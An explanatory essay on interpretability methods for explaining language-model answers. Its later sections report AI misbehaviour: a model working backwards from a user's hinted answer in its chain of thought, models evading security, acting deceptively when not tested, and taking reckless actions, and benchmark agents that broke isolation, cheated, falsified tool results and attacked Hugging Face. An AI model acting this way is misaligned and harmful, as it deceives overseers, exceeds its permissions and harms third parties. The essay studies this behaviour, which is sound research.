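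The main assumptions are that different inputs leave different activations and that every possible output can be produced by some activation. An unlimited map can then act as a lookup table. It can recover the original inputs from the activations, compute what the program would answer after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the network only passes on a result that the map has computed.

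This explains how such maps could fit language models with random weights. The most flexible maps also fitted trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the Mary and John task.

The usual reply is to restrict the map to a linear one. Later layers read activations through dot products, so they can easily use information that lies along a straight direction. Linear maps also gave more sensible results in the experiments. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained, while the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly from the start. Testing on new cases also helps, since flexible maps trained on one set of names did badly on names they hadn't seen.

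Under the definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), a network implements a program only relative to a class of permitted maps. The paper discusses a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers couldn't find the expected steps in sets of neurons, but they could after rotating the space of activations.

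In one of their examples, a circuit stores whether the first pair of objects matches, along with the final answer, which it computes directly from all four objects. These two values are enough to work out whether the second pair matches. A permissive map would therefore include "the second pair matches" as a step in the computation, although the circuit never computes it separately.

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (*Parasite Features*, 2026) tested an invented grammar rule in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones. No competent model of English should follow it. But Pythia 1B has one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map joined the two, so swapping the subject's gender changed the verb.

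Nobody would seriously propose that rule, but the researchers got a similar result for a step that had seemed plausible in Llama 3.1 8B, carrying the one in two-digit addition. Using a linear map, they found two dimensions that seemed to control the carry. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them, though the researchers concede that other components might have compensated.

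A useful check compares ordinary inputs with the intervention. For real subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lie in the region where the intervention produces plural verbs. For the false features, the inputs differed along one direction, but the outputs changed along a perpendicular one. So linear maps still rule out a lot, but a high score with one doesn't establish that the model uses the variable.

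### Arbitrary stories or several true ones

One could conclude from this that explanations are arbitrary, and that an analyst reports whichever one the method happened to find. The counts from small networks are the best evidence for this. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification, so the explanations didn't differ just because one was more detailed.

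The more charitable conclusion is that one computation can have several true descriptions. Geiger and colleagues point out that one can accurately describe the same training procedure as gradient descent, as a particular version of it called Adam, or as Adam with a given learning rate. Classical mechanics also has two formulations that start from different quantities and make identical predictions.

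But true descriptions have to be compatible. "The documents disagreed" fits both stories about the loan network, while "the network only compares them" rules out counting and can be refuted by an experiment. Ablating n2 when both documents mention a job raises the score from 0 to 2, so the network wrongly flags the application. Ablating n1 when only the form mentions a job leaves the score at 1, so the application is still flagged and "the network only counts" is wrong as well.

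Neither conclusion seems right in general. Two explanations conflict if they predict different results for the same experiment, even if both sound sensible. If they predict the same results for every experiment, the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. The studies of small networks show that common tests leave too many candidate explanations, but they don't show that there is no fact about which one is correct.

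The difference matters to someone who is told that "the model answered X because of Y". If explanations were arbitrary, this would tell her little, because another analyst could have named Z on equally good grounds. If several explanations can be true, Y may well have mattered, but Z may have mattered too. The applicant whose form lists a job missing from her tax record can rely on the advice that making the documents agree would remove the flag, because both analyses support it. She shouldn't infer that the network treated her form in particular as unreliable.

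### A test between independent teams

Researchers could measure how far this problem affects real answers by giving the same answers to separate teams. No published study seems to have done this for individual answers from a language model. Sharkey and colleagues tie understanding to successful prediction and practical use, which suggests comparing what the teams' explanations predict as well as the units they name. A test might go like this:

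1. An organiser chooses a model and about forty answers, including mistakes and some answers with planted causes. For each answer, the organiser also names the alternative to compare it with.
2. At least three teams explain the answers without contact. They use different kinds of units, or dictionaries from different random starts. One team repeats its work with a new dictionary, to measure how well its method agrees with itself.
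3. After the teams have submitted their explanations, they all receive the same list of changes, such as rewordings of the prompt and swaps of whole activations. Each team predicts the model's new answers.
4. Another group makes the same predictions after reading only the prompts and the original answers.
5. The organiser makes the changes and publishes all the predictions with the results.

Raw agreement would be misleading, because most changes will probably leave the answer alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

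κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teams each predict a changed answer in 20% of cases. They would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of cases by chance alone. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The group that sees only the text is an important control. Two teams may agree that "California" mattered in answering a question about Kobe Bryant because both know where he played. Their agreement is evidence about what happened inside the model only if they also predict its behaviour better than the text-only group does. The planted causes help show when teams agree on the same wrong explanation.

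Teams might name different units and still make the same correct predictions, which would support the idea that several descriptions can be true. The organiser could compare the explanations themselves by adapting a method from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which translates circuits into simpler shared representations. A circuit can also be translated in more than one way, so predictions should probably count for more.

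Teams must also be allowed to skip answers they can't explain well, because Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The organiser should publish how often each team skipped an answer, since teams that explain only the easiest answers could agree almost perfectly.

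## Whether the methods reach long answers from frontier models

Several teams could compare their explanations of forty answers only if the answers were very short, because an attribution graph explains the choice of one token. In most published traces, such as the one for the Dallas prompt, that token is the whole answer. People more often want to know why a model wrote several paragraphs of advice, or why an agent took an action after hours of work.

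### What a 2,000-token answer would cost

An experienced analyst needs about two hours to read one attribution graph, according to an estimate that Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, take from earlier work led by Jack Lindsey. An answer of 2,000 tokens fills about three pages, and explaining every token would take

2,000 graphs × 2 hours = 4,000 hours

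or roughly two years of full-time work. If the graphs gave satisfying insight for only a quarter of the tokens, as they did for Lindsey and colleagues' prompts, the analyst would end the two years understanding about 500 of them.

The estimate is too high in one respect, because much of the work carries over from one graph to the next. In the transformers behind most chatbots, later tokens can't change the activations at earlier ones. A feature active at token 300 therefore has the same strength in the graphs for tokens 301 and 2,000, and the analyst needs to label it only once. Many tokens also need no explanation, because spelling or grammar almost completely determines them. If one token in fifty involves a real choice, forty graphs are enough and the work takes two weeks, but someone has to find those forty tokens.

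The estimate is too low in another respect, because the two hours are for short prompts. With Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features, whereas the last token of a 2,000-token answer could depend on 470,000. Pruning removes most of them, but the causes that remain may be far apart in the text. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a neuron's activation in Llama 3.1 8B came from the preceding eight tokens. Those tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, neurons depended increasingly on text further back, even though the test documents were only 128 tokens long.

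### Automatic grouping

Analysts spend much of the two hours working out what each feature does and which features belong together. Birardi and Paulo automate this with a method called probe prompting. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, and fixed rules then classify each feature by where it is active across all of them.

One feature in the Dallas graph for Google's Gemma 2 2B was active on the word "is". In variations of the prompt, it was also active on "the" and "as", always shortly before "capital", so the rules classified it as a feature that makes the model say "capital". The original prompt alone would not have ruled out a detector for "is". The other possible roles are features for one particular word, for a family of related words, and for a relation or context. Features with the same role and name form a group.

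The method sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. A person who simplified the same graph by hand used 21 features in five groups. The larger selection omits less, with a replacement score of 0.53 compared with 0.30 for the manual one, but it is harder to check by eye because a group may contain dozens of features.

Birardi and Paulo therefore tested the groups by intervention. To turn an answer about one state into an answer about another, they suppressed the first state's groups and strongly amplified the second's. With Texas as the target, the automatic groups redirected the model to "Austin" from 40 of the other 49 states, and the hand-made Texas groups from 38. The test also worked on other kinds of question, though not equally well:

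| Questions | Swaps tested | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer, so the difference must come from which features the groups contain. A swap counted as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers also searched for a strength that worked. They gave the random sets the same chances, so the comparison is fair. It shows that the groups can redirect an answer, but not how much each group contributed to the original answer.

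### Automatic labels, and two that point the wrong way

Arora and colleagues' ADAG, published in April 2026, automates the whole sequence from tracing to written labels. It uses the model's own neurons instead of learned features. For every neuron in the graph, it calculates which input words the neuron's activation came from and which candidate tokens the neuron promoted or suppressed. It then scores how alike two neurons are in each respect. If a is the similarity of their inputs and c the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

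2ac / (a + c)

A pair of neurons with a = 0.9 and c = 0.6 scores 0.72. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, c is negative and the pair scores 0, no matter how similar their inputs are. This keeps opposing neurons out of the same group, where their effects would cancel. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand.

One language model then labels each group and another scores the labels, much as OpenAI did for neurons in 2023. Each group gets labels for the words it responds to and for the tokens it promotes. Arora and colleagues compared these labels with those of a human expert on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. The automatic labels averaged 0.77 for inputs, compared with the expert's 0.78, and 0.81 for effects on the output, compared with the expert's 0.65. Each automatic label was the best of twenty attempts, which gave the method some advantage.

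The results on the Dallas question itself also looked sensible. Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect when switched off alone.

A more realistic test used a long answer. A user tells Llama that its diet advice has been ridiculous, that five pills are left over from breakfast, and that there is no time to check which one comes next. Sometimes the model recommends taking all five at once. Arora and colleagues traced more than 150 versions of this message, but only at the last position before the model began its reply. They sorted the neurons into 20 groups, then switched a group off or doubled its activity, and had the model write 50 replies after each change. When they left the neurons unchanged, 28% of the replies contained harmful advice.

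| Group's label | Harmful replies, group off | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behaved as their labels suggest. Something about the word "pills" makes the model cautious, and something about "ridiculous" weakens that caution. Traces at only one position gave a useful explanation of a whole reply, because whether the model responds cautiously or complies depends heavily on its state before it starts writing.

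The last two labels are misleading. Harmful advice disappeared when the "medication safety deflection" group was switched off, although the label suggests it would become more common. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the number of harmful replies, when the label suggests the model would become safer. Arora and colleagues think the third group is involved in following instructions in general, which its label doesn't suggest either. The labels may correctly describe what the neurons respond to, but an analyst who relied on them without the interventions would have been wrong about why the model gave dangerous advice.

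Tracing the position before the reply can help explain whether the model complied, but it can't fully explain a claim in the fourth paragraph if that claim depends on something the model wrote in the second.

### Explanations that are faithful to the graph

Most readers find even a labelled graph hard to follow. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that explains such results in ordinary prose. The application analyses OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and gives the resulting diagrams and data to a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which writes the explanation.

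ELIA also checks the text that Qwen writes. Qwen extracts the factual claims, and a program compares the numerical ones with the data from the analysis. Qwen checks the vaguer ones itself, under strict rules. In the overview of the circuits, 45 of 46 claims passed, and in two more detailed views, 96% passed.

Eidt and Feldhus call this a faithfulness check, but it compares the text only with the analysis, not the model. If a graph wrongly shows a "Texas" feature leading to "Austin", a sentence that repeats the mistake will pass. They tested the circuits separately on a few prompts, and removing the traced features and paths changed the output much more than removing random ones. That is evidence that the circuits matter to the output, but it doesn't test the sentences about them.

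ELIA's own example shows how little a correct description can explain. For "The capital of France is", it found early features for "article usage" and country-related information, then features for country-related terms, and finally features for geographical knowledge. This may be an accurate description of the graph, but it would fit the same question about Germany equally well, so it can't explain why the model answered "Paris" and not "Berlin".

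Eighteen computer science students tried the application and then answered multiple-choice questions about each page. Beginners got 95% right and experts 100%. The prose evidently helps people understand the analysis, or at least beginners can follow it. But this makes errors in the analysis more serious, because more people will believe them.

### Following influence from sentence to sentence

Another way to handle long answers is to trace larger pieces. In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz proposed a graph of a whole chain of reasoning in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. The nodes are tokens or sentences of text instead of units inside the model, and each edge measures how much an earlier piece influenced a later one. Researchers can estimate this influence in several standard ways, for example by altering the earlier piece and seeing how the probability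 of the later one changes.

The method sets negative influences to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated piece add up to 1. It then adds up the indirect routes, with the same kind of matrix sum that gives a feature's total influence in an attribution graph:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

For example, a patient might send a model her scan result and age. The model might write that the tear is large and then recommend surgery.

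| Influence on the recommendation | Direct | By way of the first sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan result | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Age | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.42 |

Here the model's first sentence has a direct influence of 0.6 on the recommendation, and that sentence depends on the scan for 0.8 and on the age for 0.2. The scan mattered more than the age when influence through the first sentence is included. Counting only direct influence would make the age appear to matter three times as much as the scan.

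Walker and Ewetz tested the method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It was more faithful than methods that ignore indirect influence, with average gains of up to 40%. It also scales well. A 2,000-token answer made up of 20-token sentences has 100 sentences and at most 4,950 links between them, most of which an analyst could ignore.

But the rescaling leaves some influences out of the explanation. If the patient's age counted against surgery, setting negative influences to zero removes her age. And because the influences add up to 1, the graph attributes everything to the text and nothing to what the model learned in training. Walker and Ewetz say that the graph is not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. A patient can still use it to see which parts of her message mattered, which may be all she needs, and an analyst can use it to choose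 which sentences to trace internally.

### What models say about their own reasoning

The easiest way to get an explanation of a long answer is to ask the model, but its explanation may not describe how it produced the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. Their graph of that sum showed separate routes for the size and the last digit, and no sign of carrying. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts written for people, and learned to add by a separate process during training.

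That explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes first and often does influence the answer, which makes it harder to judge. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round the result down, in a prompt where the user mentioned getting 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by five, so the model had worked backwards from the user's answer.

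The researchers checked this by suppressing groups of features along the route from the user's 4 to the 0.8, and the later features and the output mostly changed as the graph predicted. The chain of thought was accurate about one step, since the model did use the 0.8 it had written to reach 4. But it wrongly presented the 0.8 as a calculated cosine, when the model had derived it from the user's 4.

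Other prompts gave different results. For example, when the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph agreed with its written steps. These cases were hand-picked and come from a model released in 2024, so they show that a stated reason can be false and that a trace can sometimes reveal this, but not how often either happens.

### Scoring a whole chain of thought

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, published a method in May 2026 that tries to make the comparison automatic. Its output is a score for one chain of thought, which is higher if the text and the internal computation seem to differ. It works like this:

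1. For each sentence, find the tokens at which the model was least certain. The measure is entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06.
2. Replace each of these tokens with an alternative, let the model finish the sentence again, and measure how much the sentence and the model's next predictions change. Keep the tokens that matter most.
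3. Build an attribution graph for the sentence using only those tokens.
4. Have a small trained network compress each graph into a vector. Compare the sequence of these vectors with a second sequence, made from the model's average activations at each sentence.

The first three steps reduce the resources needed to trace long answers, cutting the number of traced tokens by 62–69% and peak memory by about half. An earlier method that traced every token ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte chip for two of the four sets of questions, even though the model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small.

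The detector classified 69% of chains correctly on logic questions, 78% on questions about common misconceptions, and 77–78% on mathematics and biology. A language model given only the text of the same chains scored between 53% and 74%, so the internal information appears to help.

But "right" here means agreement with human annotators, who looked for visible signs such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance. The annotators didn't know what the model had computed. They might well have passed Haiku's chain about the cosine, because it looks orderly. The detector may therefore have learned partly to predict which chains look suspicious to people. A better test would use chains where researchers planted a hint and know whether the model used it.

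An accuracy of 78% is also too low to rely on a single verdict. If one chain in ten is unfaithful and the detector is right 78% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful chains, it will flag 7.8% of all chains correctly and 19.8% wrongly, so fewer than three flags in ten will be correct. Detectors trained on one subject also did not always work on another, and they transferred especially poorly to or from mathematics. Even a correct flag only casts doubt on the stated reason, without identifying the real one.

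### What Anthropic has reported about deployed models

Researchers mostly apply these methods to open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. For frontier models, nearly all the evidence comes from developers, since they have the activations. Anthropic publishes more of it than most developers, in the system cards released with its models.

Anthropic tried using activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features to investigate Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour. The case of the rigged code tool comes closest to fully explaining one answer from a frontier model of that time, because an attribution graph supported what the activation readings had suggested. But the answer was a single number, and the researchers knew in advance where the discrepancy was.

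In April 2026, Anthropic used internal analysis on a much larger scale with Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card, describes an automatic search through transcripts from the model's training that flagged those in which certain features were active above the 99th percentile. The search found episodes in which the model manipulated others strategically, got around security measures or broke rules. In some cases, features for guilt and shame were active while the model used an improper workaround to deal with files.

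Searching for active features is a sensible way to deal with length, because calculating a feature's strength at millions of tokens takes little compute and people only have to read what the search flags. But the search only finds moments worth explaining and doesn't explain them. An active "guilt" feature suggests that the model represented its action as wrong, or perhaps only that the text related to wrongdoing, but it doesn't show why the model went ahead.

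Anthropic also used a version of the model that described activations in words. Like a natural language autoencoder, it could invent things, and checking whether a description repeated across positions was only a partial safeguard. In another test, the researchers steered the model along directions for emotional states. Surprisingly, steering toward positive states increased destructive actions, while steering toward negative ones reduced them. This is causal evidence about the model's tendency to act destructively, but it doesn't establish that such a state caused any particular destructive action.

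The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which followed later the same month, reports that the model was more deceptive when Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also behaved worse when Anthropic did this.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This counts against the explanation that the model doesn't notice it is doing anything wrong, but it doesn't explain why the user's goal outweighs that awareness.

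| Model | Behaviour | Tool | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Reported 491 when a tool returned 492 | Readings of activations | An attribution graph agreed |
| Mythos Preview | Destructive actions | Directions for emotional states | Steering changed how often they occurred |
| Opus 4.7 | Less deception in tests | Representation of being tested | Suppressing it increased deception |
| Mythos 5 | Reckless actions for a user's goal | Interpretability analyses | They indicated awareness of wrongdoing |

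Only the first row contains an explanation of a particular answer. The other rows describe what a model tends to do or what it represents while doing it, which is mostly what a developer needs to know before a release.

Much of the rest of a safety assessment relies on reading what models write. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that monitoring the chain of thought misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that the evaluators are mostly models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The second objection also applies to automatic labels when similar models write and judge them.

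### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, people outside OpenAI needed an explanation of what one of its frontier models had done. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

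For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026), two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought.

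Both sources contain only text, not activations. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so METR couldn't have recorded its activations. METR also couldn't run those agents again from the same point with one thing changed, which is the simplest test of an explanation.

METR reached a fairly specific account from the text. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's setup had no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

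The agents' actions support this account independently of what they wrote about their motives. Agents that only wanted the answers would have had little reason to continue once they could generate the flags. But they spent days trying to replace the target programs and falsify their records, which makes sense only if they expected someone or something to check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of agents also wrote to one another about the same goal, and with so many messages, that goal probably had something to do with why they acted.

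It is less clear why individual agents joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and wrote that it would help the others. METR concluded that they were generally inclined to help their peers. That may be right, but a researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, so an agent might have treated a message as an instruction and only afterwards described complying as a favour. As with Haiku's cosine, we can't tell from the text alone which explanation is right.

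METR also had doubts about its own reading of the transcripts. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. These analyst agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case, invented differences between two datasets in another, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had falsified, though all the examples METR found were small tests.

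Reading graphs for everything an agent wrote is impractical here, because at two hours per token, a single transcript of two million tokens would take 4 million hours, or about 2,000 working years. An investigator with access to the model could still use internal methods at a few selected points, such as when an agent has read a request from the message board and is about to write its first command against Hugging Face. The investigator could replace the request with a neutral message and see whether the agent still attacks. If it doesn't, a probe or a swap of activations could help establish whether the model had treated the request as an order or as a chance to help.

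Even a good answer to that would explain only the decision at that point. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants such investigations to examine whether misbehaviour stems from particular training runs that rewarded it, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope of the August investigation. To find out, researchers would probably have to compare versions of the model saved at different stages of training, and OpenAI would have to give them access.
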